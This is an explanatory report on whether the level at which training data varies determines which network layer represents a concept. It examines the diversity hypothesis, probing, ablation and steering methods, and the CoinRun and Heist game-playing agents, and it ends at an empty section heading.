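# Does the level at which training data varies determine which layer of a network holds a concept?

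## What do "layer", "concept" and "level of variation" mean here?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a sequence of computations called layers. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers that govern these computations until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody decides in advance what each layer will compute. Researchers who examine a trained network find layers that carry information a person can name, and different kinds of information tend to appear at different depths. What determines the depth? In particular, if the training examples differ mainly in one respect, does that determine which layer represents it?

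Suppose a housing company trains a network on photographs of its furnished flats to predict whether someone in a wheelchair could get from the door to the window. The flats have thousands of layouts but only three kinds of furniture: one chair, one table and one bed. The photographs therefore vary greatly in arrangement and hardly at all in furniture. One might expect the trained network to represent arrangement clearly, with something inside it that responds to blocked doorways, and to represent kinds of furniture poorly, because memorising three shapes would be enough. One might also expect a particular layer to represent arrangement, and a different layer to do so if the company had instead photographed thousands of different pieces of furniture in a single layout.

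The 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision*, about a game-playing network, proposed the "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to arise at a level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level.

### Layers, activations and features

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. In a mid-sized language model, a layer produces a few thousand numbers for each word or word fragment. These can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, where similar inputs are close together. A feature is a direction in this space, or a single unit (one of the numbers), that responds to some property of the input. A concept is a property of the input or situation that a person can name, such as "there is a coin here" or "this sentence is false".

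Researchers use "concept" and "feature" in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, counts any reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. It reserves "feature" for structures that also have a causal effect on what the model does. A looser sense of "feature" that doesn't require a causal effect suits this report's question better, because experiments have to test whether a feature has any effect.

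Layers in some networks are less separate than the word "layer" suggests. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The activations after layer 20 equal the encoded input plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. Information that layer 5 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a later layer cancels it, so finding a concept at layer 20 does not show that layer 20 computed it.

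### Levels of abstraction and levels of variation

A property's level of abstraction is its distance from the raw input. Pixels and edges are low, objects are in the middle, and rules and plans are high. A training set's level of variation is the level of abstraction at which its examples differ. The photographs of flats vary at the level of arrangement, which is a little above single objects.

This ranking is loose, and Lu and Yang (2019) tried to replace it with an exact scale in *Not All Features Are Equal*. They define a feature of level *k* as one that needs *k* − 1 hidden layers before a final linear step can use it. In their example, the network takes three numbers and should output 1 when the product of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is positive and *x*₃ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A single threshold handles *x*₃, so it has level one. The pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) has level two because it needs a hidden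 layer first, since no straight line separates the points where the two signs agree from the points where they differ. When Lu and Yang trained an ordinary network on this problem, *x*₃ passed through the first hidden layer intact and was mixed with everything else in the second, so even in a toy network one layer can carry features of several levels.

The definition is precise, but it would make this report's question partly circular. If "higher level" means "needs more layers", higher-level features appear in later layers by definition, whatever the data. The level of a property has to come from how a person would describe the input, not from the network.

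### The existence claim and the location claim

The diversity hypothesis can be read in two ways. The existence claim is that variation in the training data at a given level determines whether clean features of that level form. The location claim is that this variation determines which layer those features form in.

Evidence for the existence claim can leave the location claim untested, though people often treat it as evidence for both. Suppose the housing company trains one network on ten layouts and another on ten thousand, and only the second develops readable arrangement features, in its third layer. This result supports the existence claim, but it doesn't test the location claim, because the first network has no such features to compare by layer. Testing the location claim requires two networks that both represent the concept but were trained on data that varies at different levels,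 and a measurement of the concept's depth in each.

Results from a single trained network can't distinguish the claims either. If a network trained on varied objects has clean object features in its middle layer, that fits the existence claim and the location claim equally well. It also fits the possibility that a network with that architecture represents objects in its middle layer regardless of its training data.

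### Variation that changes the answer and variation that does not

Differences between examples are task-relevant variation if they change the correct output and nuisance variation if they do not. In the flats, moving the table in front of the door changes the answer, but changing the wallpaper does not.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give these notions an exact form. They use mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let *x* be the input, *y* the correct output and *z* a layer's activations. A property *n* is a nuisance when *I*(*y*; *n*) = 0, meaning that the wallpaper gives no information about the answer. The activations are sufficient when *I*(*z*; *y*) = *I*(*x*; *y*), so that nothing relevant to the answer has gone missing, and they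 are invariant to *n* when *I*(*z*; *n*) = 0. For sufficient activations that depend on the nuisance only through the input, Achille and Soatto prove that

*I*(*z*; *n*) ≤ *I*(*z*; *x*) − *I*(*x*; *y*).

The right-hand side is the information that the activations keep about the input beyond what the answer requires. If training reduces this surplus to zero, the activations keep no information about the wallpaper. This helps because blocked doorways may happen to be more common in the training set's blue rooms, and a network without access to wallpaper can't learn that coincidence. Achille and Soatto also show that when each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, the last layer is the least sensitive to nuisances, provided it is still sufficient. In networks with connections that skip layers, individual layers don't strictly meet the condition on inputs, but larger blocks do.

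"More variation" therefore has no single predicted effect on a layer. More variety in wallpaper favors removing information about it from the late layers, while more variety in what stands in front of the door favors keeping information about what is there. If a study reports only that its data became more diverse, we can't predict which effect to expect.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, changed which properties were relevant to a task while keeping their level of variation the same. They generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained image networks to classify by one of the three. After training, a simple classifier could recover the relevant property from the activations more accurately than before, unless accuracy had already been at its ceiling. It recovered the irrelevant properties less accurately than before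 training, though still better than chance. Hermann and Lampinen examined only the upper layers, so their result shows how relevance affects the strength of a property's representation there, but not which layer in the whole network represents the property most strongly.

### Four senses in which a layer can hold a concept

The word "hold" hides a further ambiguity. A layer may hold a concept in the sense that

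- a probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations, can recover it;
- a person can interpret single features of the layer as standing for it;
- the activations are invariant to everything else, so that they change with the concept and with little besides;
- later layers use it, so that removing it changes the output.

These can pick out four different layers. The table gives invented numbers for the concept "something blocks the doorway" in a six-layer version of the flats network. The best value in each column is in bold.

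| Layer | Probe accuracy on new photographs (%) | Doorway features that a person can name (%) | Change in activations when everything else in the photograph changes (0 = none) | Fall in the network's accuracy when the concept is absent from this layer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 4 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 2 | 73 | 19 | 0.81 | 3 |
| 3 | 90 | **46** | 0.62 | 9 |
| 4 | 95 | 31 | 0.44 | **22** |
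| 5 | **96** | 17 | 0.27 | 10 |
| 6 | 94 | 12 | **0.11** | 4 |

A pattern like this could arise naturally. In layer 3, each unit responds to one thing, which a person can identify by looking at the photographs that activate the unit. By layer 5, the same information is spread over many units, so a probe can recover it by combining them, but a person can't. Later computation uses the concept from layer 4, and removing it after that does less damage because the network has already used it to form its answer. By layer 6, little remains except information relevant to the answer, so the wallpaper and the light make almost no difference. Layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 could therefore each be a correct answer to the question of which layer holds "blocked doorway".

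The diversity hypothesis is about features that a person can interpret, and by that definition layer 3 holds the concept. But much of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from probes, which would place the concept in layer 5.

### How researchers find the peak layer

A concept's peak layer is the layer where a stated measure is highest. The usual measure is a linear probe's accuracy on held-out inputs.

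1. Collect inputs and label each for the concept, say 1,000 photographs with a blocked doorway and 1,000 without. Set some of them aside for testing.
2. Run every input through the trained network, leaving its weights fixed, and record the activations *h* at each layer.
3. For one layer, fit the probe *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*). The matrix *W* gives each activation a weight, *b* is a constant, and *g* turns the total into a predicted label. Fitting adjusts only *W* and *b*.
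4. Score the probe on the inputs set aside.
5. Repeat the fitting and scoring for every layer and plot accuracy against depth. The highest point marks the peak layer.

The probe is deliberately weak because a more powerful classifier might compute the concept from lower-level information, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the layer. Even with a linear probe, small choices can change the result. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well emotions could be recovered from models that process text, sound and images. An even simpler readout, which assigns each input to the nearest class average, was right 24 to 40 percent of the time on the raw activations. Rescaling the activations and removing the correlations between them raised its accuracy to more than 90 percent.

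A peak can also be nearly flat. In the invented table, layers 4 to 6 differ by at most two points, so a different split of the photographs might move the peak. For reasons like this, Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report the trend across layers as well as the peak, and to repeat the measurement with different random seeds and data splits.

### Probes on random labels

A probe may still score highly only because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model with two layers that take context into account. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammatical information doesn't help predict random tags,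 so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an additional hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because it could memorise nearly all the random tags, its high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

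The check changed which ELMo layer came out best for part of speech. The first layer had the highest accuracy, at 97.2 percent against 96.6 for the second, but the second had the highest selectivity, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer, being nearer the input, gives easier access to each word's identity, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task fixes one tag per word, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this makes the control a rather trivial memorisation exercise that looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control fell substantially when the probes ran on a model with random weights, so the control measures the layer as well as the probe. This matters when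 comparing ELMo's layers. The second layer is more selective than the first only because its control accuracy was lower, at about 65 percent against 71, and its accuracy on the real task was slightly worse. That is good evidence that the layers encode word identity differently, but weaker evidence that the second represents grammar better.

Researchers now design controls around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate internal states that led to success from states that did not. A probe could have done this merely by inferring a state's position in the text and predicting from the success rate at that position, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest scored higher than this control, by an average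 of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Interventions that test use

No control on labels can show that later layers use what a probe recovers. For that, researchers alter the activations and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property and measure the damage. In the simplest case the method takes the direction *w* that a probe has learned and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

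*h̃* = *h* − (*hᵀw* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

The rest of the network then runs on *h̃*. In tests on the language model BERT, how accurately a probe recovered a property did not correlate with how important that property was to the model's own task. If performance drops after a property is removed, that is evidence that the network uses it. The lack of a drop is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the property because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may carry a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way.

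In steering, the researcher adds a concept's direction to the activations and checks whether the output shifts towards the concept. Wang and colleagues compared the layer where a probe best recovered emotion with the layer where steering most changed the emotional tone of the output. They did not vary the training data, so their comparison concerns only what it means for a layer to "hold" a concept.

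| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at layer 27, the last, had no more effect than adding a random direction, while steering at layer 18 raised an outside classifier's probability of joy by 0.15. Reading and use do differ in this model, but the seven-layer gap between the best layer for the probe and the best layer for steering exaggerates the difference, because the probe had already reached 95 percent of its best accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering, and rose only slowly after that. MiniCPM-o's figure deserves less weight, because steering at four of its layers together had no detectable effect.

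A network's use of a concept may not be confined to a single layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering at one layer did not change the model's behaviour, even though probes worked nearly as well there as at any other layer. The effect faded within a few layers, whereas the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted through to the output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects a single layer for detection and a block of five neighbouring layers for steering, using a separate measure for each choice.

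### What is there before training

The last control is an untrained network with random weights, so the variety of the training examples cannot explain anything that a probe or a person finds in it.

Hermann and Lampinen could recover an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image network of moderate depth. In a second set of images, where small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger one, they could identify either letter more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent by guessing. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied the features of another image network, ResNet50, before and after training. They tested whether similarity in colour, visual structure or category label best predicted which images would activate a feature.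 Colour predicted this well in the untrained network, but labels predicted it better after training. Training therefore changed how abstract the features were, but even before training, the clusters of activity they extracted were easier to interpret than single units.

A similar caution applies to the tools used on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that splits a layer's activations into a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers commonly judge the result by how accurately it rebuilds the activations, and by whether a language model can describe each feature well enough to predict where it is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters,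 and to copies with random weights. In many settings the copies scored about as well as the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes, so a good average score is not evidence for the existence claim. The trained models did differ from the copies in how their features changed with depth. Their later layers had features that responded to a wider range of words, while most features in the random copies responded to only one word or a few at every depth.

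Of these results, one from Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet is the hardest to reconcile with the location claim. Before training, the accuracy of recovering each property fell from the last convolutional layer through the layers after it. After training, the properties irrelevant to the task still followed the same decline. Among the layers they examined, the architecture had therefore already set the best layer for an irrelevant property before training began.

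## What did the CoinRun experiments show?

The diversity hypothesis came from a 2020 study of one agent, a network that plays a simple video game called CoinRun. The researchers could interpret many features in the third of its five convolutional layers and few in the others. Those features responded to objects such as coins and buzzsaws, whose arrangement is the main difference between the game's levels. New agents trained on fewer game levels lacked most of the interpretable features, which is some evidence for the existence claim. But the researchers never changed the level at which the data varied and then compared layers, so the only evidence for the location claim is the original match between one layer and one kind of variation.

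A game level is one course for the player to complete, and is unrelated to levels of abstraction.

### The game and what varies in it

In CoinRun, the player's character starts at the far left of a game level and must reach a coin at the far right, jumping over chasms and dodging buzzsaws and enemies. The attempt ends if the character hits an obstacle or after 1,000 time steps, and only the coin gives a reward. At each step the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on its character, and picks one of nine actions. The agent in the 2020 study had no memory, so two small squares in the corner of the image showed how fast it was moving.

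Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents handle game levels they have never seen. A program builds each game level from a number called a seed, a technique called procedural generation. It first picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences how many sections the game level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same game level, so a researcher can create exactly 100 training levels by using 100 seeds.

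CoinRun's levels vary greatly in layout but very little in visual detail, and the rules never change. There are only a few types of object, although the player's character comes in several colours and the enemies have alternative sprites (the small pictures that represent objects in a game). Because the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent can learn to head there and ignore a coin that someone has moved, as *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, describes.

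### How the researchers found features

The agent learned by trial and error over about two billion time steps. Its five convolutional layers, named 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, slide small filters across the image, so each channel responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. Further layers produce two outputs, a policy that gives a probability for each action and a value function that estimates future reward. Because the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the agent's estimated chance of completing the game level, with a small discount for time.

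The researchers looked for features in three steps.

1. They calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the value, a technique called attribution. Let *A*(*x*) be the layer's activations for image *x*, and let *F* be the rest of the network, so that the value is *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)). The attribution is

   *A*(*x*) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(*αA*(*x*)) d*α*,

   where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In words, the calculation raises all the activations from zero to their real values, averages how sensitive the value is to each activation along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation.
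2. They collected the attributions for a few thousand images and used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise the layer's 32 channels as a handful of combinations. This method accepts no negative numbers, so they separated the positive and negative attributions first.
3. They looked at the image patches that activated each combination most strongly and gave it a name.

The attributions for an image add up to *V*(*x*) − *F*(0), the actual value minus the value when every activation in the layer is zero. If the actual value were 0.90 and the value at zero were 0.70, the attributions would sum to 0.20, and a visible coin might account for 0.15 of that. Positive attributions raise the value and negative ones lower it.

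In layer 2b this procedure produced features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and characters moving right. Most of these features were close to single channels. The features also helped explain the agent's mistakes. At one point the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the agent mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw.

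The features were less specific than their names suggest. For example, the coin feature also responded to the speed square in the top left corner when the character was running right at full speed. The agent did not confuse the two, because coins never appear in the left half of the image.

### Removing features from the agent

To check the names, the researchers edited the agent so that it could no longer use a chosen feature. They changed the next layer's weights so that the part of layer 2b's activations along the feature's direction *v* no longer affected that layer. Amnesic probing uses the same subtraction, but here it is a permanent part of the network. They then ran each agent on 10,000 game levels and recorded the cause of each failure.

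| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw (%) | Failed at an enemy moving left (%) | Failed at an enemy moving right (%) | Other or several causes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased the failures expected from the feature's name. Failures at enemies moving right may have risen because enemies turn round. These results show that later layers use the two features, and they are stronger evidence than a person's impression of what activates them.

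Removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them in 32.20 percent of game levels, so removing the feature had caused only about two-fifths of the possible damage. Further editing did not raise the blindness above about 50 percent without harming other abilities. The agent evidently had another way to detect buzzsaws. Since this network has no connections that skip layers, the information it used must also pass through layer 2b, in a form that the researchers' method did not pick out.

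The researchers edited features only in layer 2b. The results show that the agent uses the object features there, but not that it depends on them more than on anything in layers 2a or 3a.

### From layer 2b to the diversity hypothesis

The researchers focused on layer 2b because they found features in the other convolutional layers much harder to interpret. The earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorised colour arrangements, just enough to pick out the game's few visual patterns. The later layers seemed to contain mixtures of object combinations, which the researchers could not decipher.

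CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the agent's object features were readable. The agent's low-level features were hard to read, and the game has few visual patterns. Its high-level features were also hard to read, and the game has only a few simple rules. Based on this pattern, "Understanding RL Vision" proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to form at a given level "if and only if" the training examples are diverse enough there.

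They gave a separate argument for each direction. The argument for "only if" assumes that a person can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. An agent that keeps seeing the same few courses has no reason to learn general features. It could learn, for instance, that a certain piece of background comes 40 steps before the end, which would predict the reward well on those courses but mean nothing to a person.

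The "if" part is weaker, and the researchers didn't expect it to hold strictly. A feature must also be relevant to the task, so a network may not learn a feature for something that varies if the agent can ignore it. They claimed that variety is usually enough in practice, because a lack of variety is usually what stops a network from learning features that generalise.

The match between the game and the layer is looser than it appears. A coin looks much the same in every game level, and the seeds change where it and everything else goes. This could just as well be described as variation in arrangements, which are a step above single objects. That description would predict readable features for arrangements such as "a chasm with an enemy on the far side", but the researchers found combinations of objects in the later layers and could not decipher them. The hypothesis fits if "where the objects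 are" counts as the level that varies, but the researchers chose that description after seeing the features. They acknowledged a related problem, which is that saying exactly how CoinRun lacks variety in its visual patterns or rules would require defining a wider class of games to compare it with.

The network's design could also explain why objects appeared in the middle. Each convolution widens the area that one unit can respond to, and so does each pooling step, which shrinks the image. If the filters move one position at a time, the published sizes imply the following widths.

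| Layer | Widest patch of the image that can affect one unit (pixels) |
|---|---|
| 1a | 7 |
| 2a | 16 |
| 2b | 24 |
| 3a | 42 |
| 4a | 78, more than the whole image |

A unit in the first layer takes input from a tiny patch of the screen, while a unit in the last layer can combine information from the whole screen. A middle layer is therefore a natural place for detectors of single objects in a network like this, whatever varies in its training data.

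### Training on 100 to 100,000 game levels

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on seven different numbers of game levels, with two agents for each number. They applied the same feature-finding method to every agent, and two researchers independently rated the eight features it produced. A feature scored well if it kept responding to the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. For example, a feature that linked background scenery to success did not score well.

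Every agent completed more than 99 percent of the game levels it had trained on. For each setting, the table shows performance on unseen levels, averaged over the two agents, and the share of features that the raters found interpretable, averaged over the four ratings.

| Game levels in training | Unseen game levels completed (%) | Interpretable features, average (%) | Lowest and highest of the four ratings (%) |
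|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4 to 53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6 to 23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10 to 21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24 to 45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54 to 90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70 to 96 |

One low-scoring agent had trained on 100 game levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly as it played, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained until the end. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

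The raters often disagreed. For one of the agents trained on 100 game levels, the first rater found 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the second found 8.75 percent. Without that one high rating, the average at 100 levels would be 9 percent and would no longer drop between 100 and 300. At 10,000 levels, the first rater scored one agent 34 points higher than the second rater did, and the other agent 19 points lower. The overall trend holds despite these disagreements, since every rating at 10,000 or more levels is higher than every rating at 1,000 or fewer.

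Rater bias is a more serious worry. The raters did not see how many game levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess the number from a smooth graph of the agent's value function. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers described the results as mainly illustrative and still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The criterion that a feature's effect should "make sense" is also hard to apply. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every game level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same, but the second version makes walls look like a bad sign. A reviewer in Alignment Newsletter's *Prioritizing research on AI existential safety* found the diversity hypothesis plausible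 but hard to check, even in CoinRun, because "more interpretable" is difficult to measure.

The method could also have missed object features in the agents with little training variety. It selects the features that most affect the value, and in an agent that has memorised the time remaining, these will tend to be features that track time, even if the policy still uses a buzzsaw detector to decide when to jump. Those agents completed 63 percent of unseen game levels, so they may well have retained some ability to detect obstacles. Training a linear probe for buzzsaws on each layer would have tested this, but the researchers did not report doing so.

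### Does generalisation explain the trend?

The researchers' explanation is that variety forces an agent to learn features that generalise to new game levels, and that these are the features people can interpret. The broad trend fits this explanation. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues studied 16 games of this type, including a later version of CoinRun. They found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In the ratings above, most features also became interpretable at 10,000 levels.

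The two measures did not rise together as the number of training levels increased. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, completion of unseen levels rose by 11 points, with no clear rise in interpretability. Between 10,000 and 30,000, completion rose by just over one point and interpretability by 17. The ratings are too noisy to show whether interpretability really improves later than completion.

How much variety the training data needs also depends on the network. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained two network designs on 4,000 CoinRun levels. The design with three convolutional layers completed 78 percent of unseen levels, and a deeper design completed 96 percent. If interpretability rises with generalisation, the same training data could be diverse enough to make one network interpretable but not the other.

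Those experiments also suggest a way to separate the effect of variety from that of generalisation. With the training set fixed at 500 game levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved performance on unseen levels by penalising large weights, covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles, and sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. Penalising large weights adds no variety to the training data. If it made features more interpretable, the cause would be better generalisation, and variety would be only one way to achieve that.

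### More of the same variation

Going from 100 to 100,000 seeds gives the agent more layouts from the same generator, but the layouts still differ at the same level of abstraction. The experiment therefore tested the amount of variation, while the diversity hypothesis is about variation at a particular level. The researchers would have come closer to testing the hypothesis if they had scored every layer to see whether more layouts improved object features but left low-level and high-level features unreadable.

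The researchers scored features from the interface they had built for layer 2b, and reported no ratings for the other four convolutional layers. The low scores at 100 game levels could therefore mean that readable object features did not form, as the existence claim predicts, or that they formed in a different layer, which would support the location claim. The memorised countdown makes the first explanation more likely, but the ratings cannot rule out the second. The researchers published the trained agents, so other people could rate the remaining layers.

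Varying one kind of diversity at a time is practical. In language models, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varied four kinds separately, but it tested whether a mechanism emerged, not where. The code that Cobbe, Hesse, Hilton and Schulman released for the 16 games in *Procgen Benchmark* has one setting for the number of levels and others for appearance. A researcher can replace the usual sprites with randomly generated ones, or with plain rectangles, without changing the layouts. Two groups of agents could then train on the same 100,000 layouts, one group with rectangles and the other with generated sprites. Both would need to detect buzzsaws, so comparing the layers where each group detects them best would provide direct evidence about the location claim.

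### Varied sprites and noise

The 2020 researchers made one change of this kind, for a different purpose. They wanted to use gradient-based feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it until it strongly activates a chosen unit. In a network that classifies photographs, this often produces recognisable textures or parts of objects. In the CoinRun agent, it produced only featureless clouds of colour for every layer after the first.

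The researchers suspected that the game looked too uniform, so they retrained the agent with procedurally generated sprites. They also tried adding noise to the images, either to each pixel independently or in patches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to small changes designed to fool it. None of this noticeably improved the visualisations. Changes to the visualisation method, such as shifting the image between steps or penalising extreme colours, did not noticeably help either.

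Here the researchers increased the variety of low-level detail, but low-level features did not become easier to visualise. On a simple reading, this counts against the "if" part of the hypothesis. They explained the result by arguing that the game requires little visual skill. Even with new sprites and noise, an agent can succeed by checking for a few small groups of pixels, so the added variety did not force it to learn anything richer. They concluded that the hypothesis may need refining and that variety may have to be judged against what the task requires. The variation they added was mostly what the previous section called nuisance variation, since repainting a buzzsaw or adding noise does not change when the agent should jump.

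They also concluded that a lack of low-level variety seemed to make features at all levels hard to visualise, perhaps because the method has to work backwards through the early layers to reach the image. If so, variety at one level can affect how readable features at another level are, which the original wording does not allow for.

This attempt was the closest the researchers came to changing the level of variation, but they judged only image quality. They did not report whether object features moved to another layer when the sprites varied.

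The failure also shows how much a layer's interpretability depends on the method used to examine it. The researchers saw clouds of colour when they generated images from noise for layer 2b, but found clear detectors for coins and buzzsaws when they looked at real frames from the game. With the first method alone, they would have had no interpretable middle layer to explain.

### Five convolutional layers instead of twelve

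The study's most direct evidence about location came from a change to the network. The researchers started from an existing design called IMPALA and simplified it to make it easier to interpret. They removed the connections that skip layers, changed how the network shrinks the image, and reduced the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5. (*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later analysis that borrowed the smaller design for another game, gives the original number as 15.)

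Reducing the number of layers seemed to matter most. The object features were concentrated in layer 2b of the smaller network, but in the network with 12 convolutional layers they were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret.

Both networks were trained on the same game with the same variety of layouts, so the training data cannot account for the difference. This was an informal observation without published ratings, and the researchers also made other changes to the design. Still, it weakens the evidence that suggested the hypothesis, which was a match between one layer and one level of variation. That match arose partly because the researchers had chosen a network small enough for object features to fit in one layer. Both networks had object features, as the existence claim would predict from the variety of layouts, but the number of layers those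 features occupied depended on the architecture.

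## Do other game-playing agents show the same pattern?

In other agents that researchers have examined, information about objects usually becomes readable in early or middle layers, and information about which way to move is clearest in later layers. This loosely matches the CoinRun agent, but it is weak evidence for the diversity hypothesis because most of these analyses describe a single trained network, or several networks whose training data varied at the same level. The main exception is a 2019 experiment on simulated robot arms. Randomising the look of the scene made every layer less sensitive to appearance, but the same layer remained the least sensitive.

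### Keys and gems in Heist

The agent most similar to the CoinRun agent plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection. The player collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open matching locks and reach a gem. Researchers trained the smaller CoinRun design on an unlimited supply of generated levels because it did not learn to play well from a few hundred fixed ones. The mazes and object positions varied, but the kinds of object and the collection order stayed the same.

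The researchers then trained linear probes to predict which object the agent was currently targeting and which direction it would move. In the table, "conv" marks a convolutional layer and "fc" a fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer.

| Layer | Direction of movement (%) | Current target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| conv2a | 42.7 | 96.6 |
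| conv3a | 63.6 | **99.3** |
| conv4a | 51.7 | 97.6 |
| fc1 | 62.9 | 87.5 |
| fc2 | **67.3** | 76.8 |
| fc3 | 21.1 | 20.4 |

The researchers concluded that the network first identifies its target and then determines how to reach it. The fall in target accuracy after conv4a fits this account. The peak for direction is less convincing, because conv3a is within four points of fc2 and most of the results come from one saved copy of the agent. The table also omits conv2b, the layer that had the readable features in CoinRun.

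At conv1a, the probe for the target did no better than guessing, yet some single channels in that layer each detected one type of object with more than 90 percent accuracy: five for blue keys, five for red keys, and three for the gem. The researchers attribute this to conv1a keeping these signals in separate channels, which conv2a then combines into a form that a linear probe can use. This can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe on the entire layer could give most weight to the good channels. The size of the layer may have made that hard to learn. A convolutional layer has a number for every position in every channel, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training examples. The probe's task was also harder, since it had to identify the next object to collect and not just recognise a blue key.

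The researchers replayed the same moves in a T-shaped maze four times, with a different object at the end each time. In later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, and their average activity rose and fell almost in parallel, with correlations of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. Only the overall strength of the response depended on the object.

A probe can recover the target almost perfectly from conv3a, so the layer holds the target in that sense, but a person may not be able to interpret its features. Each of these channels responds to keys of every colour and to the gem, and sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either.

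Activations seem to track progress through the game, as they are strongly negative for places the agent still has to visit and return towards zero as it collects each object. Normally the agent went to the blue key first in 93 percent of trials. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in conv4a, it went to the green key first in 94 percent. Steering towards the gem worked best in conv1a, where it succeeded in up to 50 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent in conv2a and 3 percent in conv4a. So the best layer for steering towards the gem was the one where the probe failed, although these shifts push the network outside its normal range of activity.

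The CoinRun and Heist agents have the same design and trained on similarly varied layouts, but most of CoinRun's object features were close to single channels. This seems to count against the "if" part of the hypothesis. However, the Heist researchers demonstrated the sharing in conv3a and conv4a, where the CoinRun agent's features were also hard to read. Finding clean key detectors in the Heist agent's conv2b would make the two agents' results consistent. Either way, the Heist results bear only on the existence claim, because there is no second agent whose training varied at a different level.

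### The cheese channels

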